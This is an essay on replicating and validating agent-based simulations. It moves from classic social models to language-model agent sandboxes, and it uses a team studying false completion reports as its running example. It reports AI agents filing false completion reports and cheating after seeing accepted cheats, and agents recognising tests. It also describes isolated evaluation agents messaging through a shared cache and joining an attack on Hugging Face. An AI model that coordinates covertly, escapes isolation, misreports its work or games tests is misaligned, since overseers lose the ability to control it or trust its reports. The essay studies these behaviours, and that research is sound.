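Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato used a model to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do. In the model, moderate mobility raised trust by teaching agents to judge strangers, but too much mobility destroyed it, which served as a warning about American society. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, reproduced the rise in trust but not the collapse. Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, then studied the original code and found that agents who had just moved waited a full round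 before adjusting their willingness to deal with strangers, an assumption that Macy and Sato's article never mentions. When Will removed the delay, mobility had no effect on trust.

Macy and Sato replied that the effect came back when they also halved the learning rate, which controls how strongly each outcome changes an agent's behaviour. Trust then nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, and fell at higher mobility. They regard this as better support for their theory, because the turning point is now within the range of mobility in real countries. But the result depends on a learning rate that they changed after seeing the original result fail, and only data about people could show which rate is right.

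A replication can also reproduce a model's results and show that the conclusion drawn from them fails in longer runs. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 model of norms, in which agents can punish cheats and anyone who fails to punish cheats. Axelrod had concluded that punishing those who fail to punish could prevent cheating if the starting conditions were favourable. Galan and Izquierdo found that this was right for short runs. In the long run the starting conditions don't matter, because random mutations can eventually take the group from any state to any other, and with Axelrod's own settings cheating is common most of the time. They add that nobody had the computing power to discover this in 1986.

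### What agreement shows

Galan and Izquierdo argue for rebuilding models because many programs can express the same idea equally well, and a conclusion about the idea should hold in all of them. If a result persists when modelers change the grid, the order of events and the programming language, those choices probably did not cause it.

How much an agreement is worth depends on how independent the programs are. Suppose the research team investigating the false completion reports thinks there is a 30% chance that its sandbox result is an accident of programming. It expects an independent rebuild to reproduce such an accident 10% of the time and a genuine result 90% of the time. If the rebuild agrees, the probability of an accident falls to

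(0.3 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

If the second programmer reuses much of the code, an accident might reappear in the second simulation 80% of the time. The same agreement then lowers the probability of an accident only to about 28%.

Wilensky and Rand advise rebuilding a model from its written description before looking at the original code, because someone who reads the code too early may unconsciously copy it. Even this doesn't guarantee independence. Edmonds and Hales's two rebuilds agreed with each other but differed from the original, because both filled the same gap in the description in the same way. Modellers who have read the same literature may share many such habits, so agreement among their models is poor evidence for an assumption they all make.

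Models with really different mechanisms avoid some of this, but they raise the problem of equifinality, in which different mechanisms produce the same outcome. In the example of 40 failures a day, the varying fault and the imitation would dock exactly on their means and standard deviations, and a manager would still not know whether to fix the tool or block the messages.

Agreement between models can be evidence that a feature they share matters to the result, provided that removing the feature makes the result disappear. If false reports spread in ten otherwise different models only when agents read one another's reports, reading would probably matter in any system like those models, but we still wouldn't know whether the company's system was like them.

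Docking can't show what causes a failure in deployment because it compares models only with each other. Axtell and colleagues say that it does not replace checking a model against real data. Eckhart Arnold complains that nobody seems to have checked Axelrod's popular simulations of cooperation in this way. Without that validation, he argues, they demonstrate only logical possibilities. Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, accept much the same limit for their own work, calling their simulations "existence proofs" and leaving the burden of proof to empirical research.

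### Building the same sandbox twice

Researchers have begun to do something similar with language-model agents. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) was prompted by an incident in July 2026. Agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluation environments found traces of one another in a shared cache of software packages and used it to exchange messages. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents there, and about 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

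The sandbox is much simpler. Four agents each receive an arithmetic task and a place to save notes. Their instructions don't mention other agents, but all four share the same notes. Two of them need each other's results. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and another had to add the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, without seeing the other's number.

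A second researcher rebuilt this environment from a written protocol, without access to the original program or its results. Before comparing outcomes, both researchers recorded digital fingerprints of their designs, data and analyses so that later changes could be detected. With shared notes, the simulated pair succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private notes, it never succeeded in either version.

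The instructions also told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. In both versions, removing this clause reduced the number of runs in which agents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's notes from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Without it, the agents looked once at the start, found nothing, and did not look again after the others had written something. This is stronger evidence that the versions agree than a matching success rate, because both responded in the same way to an intervention.

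The comparison also exposed details as small as the tie-breaking rule in Riolo's model. Measured behaviour changed with the format of the models' replies and how strictly the program interpreted them. One model's rate was 28 percentage points lower in the second version. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One read the other's answer, saw that it was wrong and ignored it, but the program still counted this as access to another agent's work.

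Both builders belong to the same research group, so an outside team might still make different choices. Even perfect agreement between the simulations would not establish what caused the July incident. The rebuild shows that one ordinary sentence can trigger this kind of reading. To find out whether a similar instruction did so in July, investigators would need the prompts and logs of the agents involved.

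### Changing the language model

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, replicated the GovSim experiment with both old and new language models. Five agents fish in a lake for twelve months. The remaining fish double each month up to a limit of 100 tons, so the agents can safely take 50 tons between them from a full lake. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. As in the original, large models sustained the fishery, while smaller ones failed unless their instructions explained what would happen if everyone took too much. Curvo and colleagues also translated the instructions into Japanese, replaced the fish with rubbish that agents had to clear, and mixed models in one group. In the mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

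These changes test whether the result depends on the model or the story. They test the program much less, because Curvo and colleagues adapted the original code. They also ran each of the original set-ups only three times, so small samples are again a problem. A model that preserves the lake in all three runs might do so only 37% of the time in general, since a model with that rate would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³). Curvo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and used five runs for their new experiments.

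Different language models are less independent than they look. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and often on similar examples of helpful behaviour, so several models may share a habit for the same reason. If five models agree about how people share fish, they could all be repeating the same books, so their agreement is weak evidence about people. A shared habit is less of a problem for a claim about AI agents, because deployed agents come from the same kind of training and probably have it too. But counting each model as separate evidence still overstates the support if the models are closely related, and their agreement doesn't show what a model that behaves differently will do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

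The experimental setup can also make models agree. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a naming game in which the prompt states that two players will lose 50 points whenever they choose different actions. If every model settles on a common choice, the payoffs largely explain it, and testing more models would not show what they do without those payoffs. Similarly, ten models might all copy the false report in the research team's sandbox only because it is labeled "accepted".

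Some researchers compare language-model agents with agents that follow written rules. *SocioVerse2* (2026) proposes rerunning Schelling's model and Sugarscape with language models, and predicts that the results will match the originals about as well as repeated runs of the originals match each other. If they do, very different ways of choosing a square can produce the same segregated board. Schelling's result may also be in the language models' training data. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses both kinds of agent to study a shared resource. Cooperation collapsed quickly when the agents could neither imitate one another nor agree on group norms. Cooperation seems to need at least one of these, but it could be either, so we can't tell which one a group relies on just because it keeps cooperating.

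The research team could next bring the sandbox closer to the deployment, much as Axtell and Epstein brought Sugarscape closer to Axelrod's model. It could adopt the company's language model, then the company's prompt, then a log without labels, with enough runs at each step to detect a change. If the copying stopped when the team removed the labels, imitation would become a much less likely explanation for the company's false reports. If the copying continued through every step, the team would still have to find out whether the company's agents had read the log.

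## Validation: testing a simulation against the world

To find out whether the company's system works like the sandbox, the research team has to compare the two directly. Modellers call this validation, and people easily confuse it with two other steps, verification and calibration.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification is checking that a program does what its designer intended. Calibration is setting a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. Validation is checking that the model represents the target system well enough for a stated purpose.

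Suppose a modeller writes a program to simulate the company with 10,000 agents and an average of 40 failures a day, assuming that a shared fault makes every agent fail independently with the same daily probability p. To verify the program, the modeller can set p to 0.01 and check that it averages about 100 failures a day. To calibrate it, the modeller sets p to 0.004, which gives the observed average of 40. If the agents are actually imitating one another, the program still has no bugs and still fits the average, but it is wrong about what would happen if the company blocked messages.

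A program with a bug can also fit the data. If the modeller had accidentally simulated 20,000 agents, calibration would have given a p of 0.002 and hidden the mistake.

Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that modellers of physical events can verify their programs with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions. Validation is probably an even greater obstacle in simulations of groups of people or AI agents. A programmer knows what the program is supposed to do, but nobody has a complete description of the target system to check the program against.

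### Can anyone validate a model?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. (They call such a proof "verification", which is a much stronger sense of the word than the programmer's.)

Their argument depends on distinguishing closed systems from open ones. A mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything that bears on the conclusion, but most other things are open. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper", and then goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete rather than false, since it didn't allow for such circumstances. Groundwater models are incomplete in a similar way. They need to include how easily water passes through the rock,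 but geologists usually measure this in only some places, and over much shorter distances than the blocks in the model. The modeller has to fill in the rest with assumptions.

If the model disagrees with the data, the modeller may not be able to tell whether the main hypothesis or one of the model's other assumptions is wrong. If it agrees, two wrong assumptions may have cancelled out, or a different model might have fitted equally well. Suppose someone says they will stay home and work on a paper if it rains. A friend who finds them at home working on it can't conclude that it is raining, because they may have stayed in on a sunny day to finish the paper. A modeller who decides that a model is true because its predictions came out right makes the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

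Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can support a model to varying degrees, which they call confirmation. A model becomes more probable as it matches more observations, especially observations of different kinds.

The usual reply is that validation is meant to show that a model is accurate enough for its purpose, not to prove it true. Robert Sargent, an authority on simulation, defines validation as establishing that a model's output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". Larooij and Törnberg (2025) adopt this definition in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. By this definition, a map of the London Underground is valid for planning a train journey, even though its distances are wrong.

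Oreskes and colleagues had already encountered this reply in plans for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The modellers there asked only that a model be adequate for a given purpose, which was to show that the site complied with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also ask who decides how much accuracy is acceptable, because a modeller who can't meet a standard may propose an easier one.

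Rykiel (1996) notes that some ecologists call validation essential and others call it impossible. They disagree less than it seems, because the first group can mean testing whether a model is fit for a purpose, while the second can mean proving it correct. The objection about who sets the standard is harder to answer, but modellers can at least state the purpose and the required accuracy before they run the test. The shared-fault program might be good enough for deciding how many staff the company needs to handle next month's failures, but useless for deciding whether to block messages.

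### Four parts of a simulation to compare

Modellers can compare a simulation's inputs, agents' behaviour, process and output with those of the target system. To do this, the research team investigating the false completion reports would need to answer four questions.

| Part | Question for the research team |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Do the sandbox agents have the same prompts, tools, permissions and workload as the company's agents? |
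| Agent behaviour | Given the same task and the same log, does a sandbox agent file a false report as often as a deployed one? |
| Process | Do false reports spread along the same routes and at the same speed? |
| Output | Is the weekly number of false reports the same? |

*The Potential and Limitations of Agent-Based Simulation* (Manzo, 2014) describes an early simulation that the Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand built to explain how two agricultural innovations spread through Sweden. In the model, adopters passed on an innovation by talking to people who hadn't adopted it, and the probability that two people would talk depended on how far apart they lived. Hägerstrand set this probability using migration data, and the simulated adopters clustered in space much as the real ones did. This match is better evidence for the model than it would be if he had adjusted the probability until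 the map looked right. It still doesn't show that conversations spread the innovations, because farmers who lived close together may also have had similar soil or the same supplier.

Output is often the easiest part to compare, since organisations tend to record totals. But a single curve of totals is weak evidence. Suppose the share of the company's agents that file false reports rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Imitation would produce this shape if the share p grew at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), because copying needs both agents to copy and agents who have not yet started. The share in week t is then

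p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − h))),

where h is the week in which it reaches half and k sets the speed. With k = 0.4, it climbs from about 2% to 98% in 20 weeks.

Now suppose that the agents never read one another's reports, and that the company is introducing a badly worded prompt in stages. A few teams get it first, most get it over the next couple of months, and the rest get it later. If every agent with the new prompt files false reports, the share of agents filing them follows the rollout and could trace the same curve that imitation would produce. A simulation of imitation would then fit the totals perfectly but be wrong about the cause. Checking which teams were affected and when would probably reveal the error, because the false reports would follow the rollout schedule whether or not the teams shared a log.

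### Matching several patterns at once

Ecologists developed pattern-oriented modelling to deal with this problem, and Volker Grimm and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2005. The modeller chooses several patterns seen in the real system, preferably at different scales, and checks whether the model reproduces all of them. Each pattern may be easy to reproduce on its own, but few wrong models will reproduce every one.

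The patterns also help modelers decide what the model should contain. A forest model may not need to represent the height of the trees if it only has to reproduce the patchwork of young and old stands, but it does need to if it also has to reproduce the layers of foliage.

Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey tested three theories of how trout choose where to feed by putting each into the same simulated stream as a rule. Fish maximised their current growth under the first rule, their current chance of survival under the second, and their chance of surviving and growing to maturity over a longer period under the third. The researchers then looked for six patterns known from real trout, such as moving to the edge of the stream during floods. Only the third rule reproduced all six.

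If a wrong model has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern by luck, its chance of matching four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, provided the patterns are independent. A model that matches the company's daily totals will also match its weekly totals, so the weekly totals add no evidence. Patterns at different scales are less likely to overlap, so the team could use the company-wide total, the differences between teams, and how often a single agent relapses after filing an honest report.

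Sometimes one well-chosen pattern can distinguish two models. In *Parameter Calibration in Crowd Simulation Models using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Bode (2020) fitted two models to data on a crowd passing through a bottleneck. One model let people move freely, and the other moved them between the cells of a grid. Exit times did not favour either model, but people's speeds in front of the bottleneck favoured the free-movement model. The choice of measure also affected the parameter estimates, some of which remained quite uncertain.

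*Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling* describes a method for calibrating a simulation against several patterns in sequence, which takes less computing than testing every combination of parameters against all the patterns at once. Choi, Crooks and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of people walking indoors, using three patterns: how many grid squares each person crossed, how many people were in each small square over time, and how many were in each larger square. They then chose the parameter combinations that were most accurate on test data, to avoid ones that fitted only the calibration data.

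If each outcome is compatible with a tenth of 1,000 combinations, and the outcomes are independent, about 100 combinations remain after the first outcome, ten after the second and one after the third. But a noisy early dataset could eliminate the right combination, and later rounds would not restore it. The method also compares only settings of a single model, so if people in the building were following rules that the model doesn't contain, even the most accurate combination would be wrong.

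### Held-out data and flexible models

Test data of this kind are called held-out data because the modeller does not use them for calibration. They guard against models that fit the calibration data only because they are flexible. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five.

Suppose the company counts 10, 12, 11 and 13 false reports in four successive weeks. The best straight line has two adjustable numbers and misses each count by less than one. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four counts exactly. It then predicts 24 false reports in the fifth week and 50 in the sixth, while the line predicts about 14 in both. If the real counts are 12 and 14, the cubic's predictions are too high by 12 and 36, even though it fit the first four weeks exactly.

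Agent-based models can have far more than four adjustable parameters, and the modeller also chooses the rules. *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2018) warns that a slightly more complex model may need much more data to calibrate. More data will not always be enough. In about half of the agent-based models tested in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, the output did not determine all the parameters.

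Held-out data lose much of their value as a test once the modeller starts adjusting the model to fit them. Oreskes and colleagues observe that groundwater modellers nearly always had to do this, which made the supposed test a second round of calibration. Trying many versions of a model on the same data has the same effect. If a useless model has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 independent useless versions will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

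Even a model that passes a fair test may have the wrong mechanism. Zhao and colleagues point out that a barometer reading can predict the weather without causing it. Similarly, if the company's modeller calibrated the S-shaped curve to the first 15 weeks, it would predict the last five equally well whether imitation or the rollout was responsible. The modeller would learn more by holding out weeks in which something changed. For example, a model of imitation calibrated while messages were flowing should predict how far false reports fall when the company blocks the messages.

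Models often predict poorly when conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models was accurate. The modellers had usually either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate changes in it, and several had calibrated their models on periods too short to show the full range of conditions.

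### How researchers validate simulations with language models

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 studies validated simulations in which interacting language-model agents are supposed to represent human behaviour. Fourteen studies relied mainly on a resemblance to well-known social patterns, 12 on the judgement of people or of other language models, and 12 on comparison with human data. Some used more than one main method. Twenty-two of the 35 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 used nothing else.

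Subjective assessment covers more than judging whether an agent seems believable, although people often describe this finding that way. It also includes researchers noticing that their agents conform to the group and remarking that people do too. One person classified all the studies, so the counts could be slightly off. Larooij and Törnberg see some progress, since about half of the studies made at least some objective comparison with evidence from outside the model.

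Believability is a poor test even of individual agents. Untrained people struggle to tell AI-written text from human text, and language models tend to favour their own output when judging. Objective comparisons often reveal differences that both miss. For example, the agents' messages are longer and more polite than people's.

A simulation can also resemble known patterns and still contain large errors. One simulation of the discussion site Reddit reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment leads others to follow. The effect was stronger among the agents than among people. The simulation therefore correctly shows that herding occurs, but it would mislead anyone using it to estimate how much damage a fake like does.

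Comparing a simulation with real data doesn't help much if the data have little to do with the simulation's purpose. Some researchers simulate social media to study how a recommendation algorithm affects users, and then check whether the agents write like real users. Larooij and Törnberg suggest instead checking how agents share posts, respond to what they see, or form ties, depending on which of these the simulation is about.

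Most of the studies ran their simulation only once. One run is a poor estimate of the average when results vary as much as they do in the imitation example. The title of a more recent paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), suggests that the problem persists.

Cost is part of the reason. At June 2025 prices, Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents would cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 on a more capable one. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, with ten runs for every combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the larger figure as half a million dollars, which seems to be an arithmetic mistake.) Prices have changed since then.

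### Why believable agents do not validate the collective result

Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) warn in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* that a simulation can look right without having external validity, the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in another. One reason is that, even when the agents are convincing, interaction can turn a small error in the agents into a large error in the group.

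At the company, four failures a day start on their own and each failure leads to an average of 0.9 more, for a total of 40 a day. If the simulated agents copied one another about 6% too often, nobody reading their messages would notice, but each failure would lead to 0.95 more and the simulation would average 4/(1 − 0.95), or 80 failures a day.

A correct total doesn't validate the agents either, because errors can cancel. If the simulation had only two starters a day and each failure caused an average of 0.95 more, it would average 40 failures a day, the same as the company.

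Differences between agents can matter as much as their average behaviour. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who each join a riot once enough others have. One person needs nobody else to have joined, the next needs one other, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the others follow in turn, and everyone riots. If the person who needs one other now needs two, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical. If all 100 people have the average threshold of about 50, nobody riots.

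This is a particular problem when language models represent people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the concerns about such simulations. The problem may be smaller for the research team. If the company's agents all run on one language model, they may be very alike in deployment too, and the sandbox should reproduce that. But agents that have worked for months may have built up different memories, which a new sandbox agent would lack.

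The team also has an advantage over most social scientists, because it can repeatedly give a sandbox agent the same prompt, task and log entries that a deployed agent had, and compare how often each files a false report. If both copy a false report 3% of the time when they see one, the sandbox agent's behaviour has passed a much better test than believability.

The group could still behave differently. If 30 agents in the company read each false report, each report leads to 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 more on average, and four original false reports a day become 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If only ten agents in the sandbox read each report, each leads to 0.3 more, and the same four become 4/(1 − 0.3), or about six. The team would have to count how many agents read each report in the company's system before it could estimate how far false reports spread there.

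## How language-model agents add rival explanations

Even if each report has as many readers in the company as in the sandbox, the research team still needs to know why its sandbox agents filed false reports. The agents may have influenced one another, but their training, their instructions or the program around them could also have caused the false reports. Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulation with language models can look like an explanation while relying on information in the language model that is unrelated to the modeller's hypothesis.

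### Where the false reports could come from

The team's sandbox could produce false reports in at least six ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Source | How it could produce false reports | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Agents read a colleague's false report and copy it | Show the report to a random half of the agents |
| Training data | The model has met similar experiments in its training data and reproduces their results | Use a set-up with no published counterpart |
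| Prompt | A sentence in the instructions makes false reports seem acceptable | Remove the sentence, then reverse it |
| Surrounding code | The program gives agents no way to report a failure | Replace the language model with a simple rule, or run the agents in different software |
| Shared bias | All the agents are copies of a model that tends to overstate its work | Test one agent alone with the same history, and try other models |
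| Recognising a test | Agents spot the planted report and do what they think the experimenter expects | Ask the model what the experiment is about, then remove the clues |

These sources can combine, and a check for one may miss another. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a cheat that had been accepted than after seeing honest work. A bias shared by all the agents can't explain that difference by itself, because it would affect both groups. But some agents may have taken the accepted cheat as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. If so, the effect would depend partly on the agents recognising that they were being tested.

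### Agents that agree on a letter

Researchers have argued over most of these sources in a dispute about a simple game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five rounds, including its partners' choices. It describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, with no mention of a group or of changing partners.

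No agent had any incentive to make the whole group agree, but groups running on each of the four language models settled on a single letter. Groups running on three of the models took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Flint Ashery and colleagues concluded that conventions can emerge spontaneously among language models.

They reported two further findings. One, which they call collective bias, is that some letters won more often than chance would predict, even when single agents had no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents on Llama 3.1 that had no memory of earlier rounds picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, but M won in all 40 group runs. (The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where M won 26 runs out of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.)

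The other finding is that a committed minority, whose members always choose the same letter, can overturn a convention. With Llama 3, one committed agent among 48 could overturn agreement on Q, while overturning M took six. With Llama 2, overturning M took 16 of 24 agents. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

### The data leakage objection

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections. One concerns a rule that the program takes from the standard naming game. When two agents match, the rule removes every other word from their lists, which makes later matches on the same word more likely, whatever the language model does.

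Their main objection is data leakage, which means that the model's training data included the test scenario or its known results. Social scientists have written a great deal about coordination games, in which players do best by making the same choice. A model trained on this literature may have learned that players repeat a choice that worked and eventually agree. Its agents would then converge because the model was trained on descriptions of players converging.

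To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and questioned each one ten times. They asked whether the set-up resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the answers and checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. The models were worse at predicting convergence, though many predicted it correctly.

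This shows that leakage is possible, but not that it caused the agreement. A model may be able to describe a theory when asked about it without using it when it plays. Asking whether a set-up resembles a theory in social science also encourages the model to name one. It would have been useful to ask the same question about an ordinary office task and count how often the models still named a theory.

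### What the reply rules out

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the coded rule as a standard part of the naming game. The researchers kept the game's rules because they wanted to see how language models behave in an established experiment. That reason doesn't show how much of the agreement the rule produced. Simple programmed agents that follow the same rules also converge, along much the same curve, so convergence alone is little evidence about language models. However, the original article describes agents that see their last five rounds and choose from the full list each time, which makes the rule's contribution unclear. Running the game without the rule would show how much it contributed.

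To check for leakage, eight models were each asked five times whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and they always answered one player. So they don't seem to have recognised an experiment on groups. Knowledge of two-player games would not make a whole group agree, because if every pair kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters.

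Switching letters after a failure and repeating them after a success doesn't explain how agents reach agreement. In one set of measurements, agents on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter after 99.4% of successes and switched after 97.3% of failures. Suppose they always did this, with only Q and M available. When an agent playing M meets one playing Q, both switch, leaving one agent on each letter. When two agents match, both stay. The number of agents playing M would never change, so a divided group would stay divided. Agreement therefore probably depends on how agents respond to longer histories, or on the coded rule.

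The longer histories also explain the collective bias. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q 45.1% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, these figures would be equal. So single agents are biased, but only after certain experiences, which is why a test of agents with no memory misses the bias.

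The collective bias is evidence against two rival explanations of which letter wins: the coded rule and the model's knowledge of coordination games. The rule treats all letters alike, and knowing about coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q. But the winning letter could still reflect a bias shared by copies of one model, and the measurements are good evidence for such a bias.

The results with committed minorities rule out a script that leads every group to the same letter whatever happens. Flint Ashery and colleagues also take them as evidence against leakage, since standard advice would be to keep a convention that works. This argument seems weaker, because a player who knows about coordination games would also switch when enough partners used another letter. The size of the minority needed to change the convention is better evidence, because it was about 25% in experiments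 with people but ranged from 2% to 67% among the agents, so they were not simply reproducing the published figure. Llama 3.1's switch from Q to M without any committed agents is even harder to explain by recall of the literature, though a shared bias towards M explains it easily.

The reply concedes that leakage may ruin other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally asked models about their choices in this game, most said they had based those choices on the existing literature.

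### Copies of one model

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, makes the shared bias easier to see. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory. With two words, each remembered round has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five rounds allows 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. The researchers stored the results in a table, then ran simulated agents that only looked up their next choice. Groups of these agents closely matched groups of real language-model agents.

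The behaviour of these groups therefore follows from one model's responses and the rule for pairing agents. Interaction gives agents the histories they respond to, but the model determines the direction of the result. When groups had to choose between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

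The number of agents can also change the result. A single Llama agent chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. A safety team that tested only one or a few agents could predict the wrong outcome for a large deployment.

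All the groups in this study consisted of copies of one model. If the company's agents also run on a single model, a bias of this kind could have helped cause the failure in deployment. The team would then need to know whether its sandbox used the same model.

### Prompts that give the answer away

Barrie and Törnberg questioned models about one experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) does this for a whole field, as part of an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human societies. The name comes from its six criteria:

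- Profile: agents differ in background, values, personality or role.
- Interaction: agents respond to what other agents do, and the researcher doesn't just tell them what others chose.
- Memory: agents keep a record of earlier rounds.
- Minimal control: the prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: the model can't work out what the experiment is about.
- Realism: researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theoretical model.

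The criteria came from a pilot review of 39 papers, of which 35 broke at least one. The latest version, from September 2026, covers 576 studies in 350 papers. Of these studies, 91.1% broke at least one criterion, only 14 met all six, and the rest left out information needed to judge them. Among studies that gave enough information, more than 80% met each of the criteria for profile, interaction and memory, but only 46.7% met the criterion for minimal control, 37.7% for unawareness and 36.1% for realism.

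To measure awareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in the pilot. The auditors think the problem is growing as models become more capable. They may be right, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so the choice of studies could explain part of the increase.

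The auditors also had the six models classify whether the prompts steered agents towards the expected result. On average, the models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering, but this is a rough estimate, since the figure was 72% for GPT-5.6 and only 27% for Gemini 3.7. Agreement with human judges on 33 simulations was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.49.

The auditors then reran five published experiments, changing them to meet the criteria. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. After the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%, so the prompt had produced a good part of the original result.

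Another experiment concerned social balance, the theory that relationships tend towards patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompts told agents who was friends with whom, and 61% of the groups of three ended up balanced. When agents had to work this out from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. Hiding the relationships made the theory harder to recognise, but it also deprived agents of information they needed to follow it, so the fall alone doesn't show that recognition was responsible. The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence, because they often named the theory there when the purpose was obvious.

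Some results disappeared after the auditors' changes, but in a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents still ended up with very many friends.

The auditors exclude studies of how groups of AI agents themselves behave. A safety team therefore doesn't need diverse agents if the real ones are identical, and it doesn't need to compare them with people. But steering and recognition would still be problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* guards against steering by keeping words such as "gaming" and "exploitability" out of its simulated agents' prompts. The research team could check whether its prompts mention false reports, copying or honesty.

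### Effects of the software and the data

The software that connects agents can matter as much as the agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) examines how confidential information, such as an account number or a diagnosis, passes from one agent to another that shouldn't have it. It compares eight frameworks, which are programs that carry messages between agents and manage their shared memory, using the same 485 scenarios, language model, prompts and tools. The rate of unauthorised leaks was 43.4% in AutoGen and 0.3% in Google ADK.

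Frameworks can also change how information spreads. In a hierarchy of seven agents on AutoGen, a secret reached an agent that shouldn't have it in 34.0% of runs when the holder could contact such an agent directly, but in 2.8% when the holder had to go through an intermediary. On LangGraph the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest the difference arises because agents on AutoGen have to repeat the secret in each message, whereas LangGraph keeps it in a shared state, though they don't claim that this is the only cause. Someone who tested only LangGraph might conclude that intermediaries don't reduce leaks, when the result could be due to the framework.

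Removing the language model from a simulation is one way to expose the effect of the code. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a version of its simulation in which written rules make all the decisions. The simulated AI companies still behave differently from one another, because the program sets each company's learning speed based on words such as "aggressive" or "safety" in its profile. If those differences had appeared only in the version with a language model, someone could easily have attributed them to the model.

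The way researchers build their data can also produce a misleading signal. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether a secret could affect agents' behaviour even when no agent revealed it. They ran each scenario twice, with a different secret each time, and kept 244 pairs in which no agent disclosed the secret. They then trained a classifier to tell the two runs apart from features such as the number of tool calls. After five turns, it was right 56.6% of the time, significantly better than chance, which made it look as if the secret had affected the agents' behaviour.

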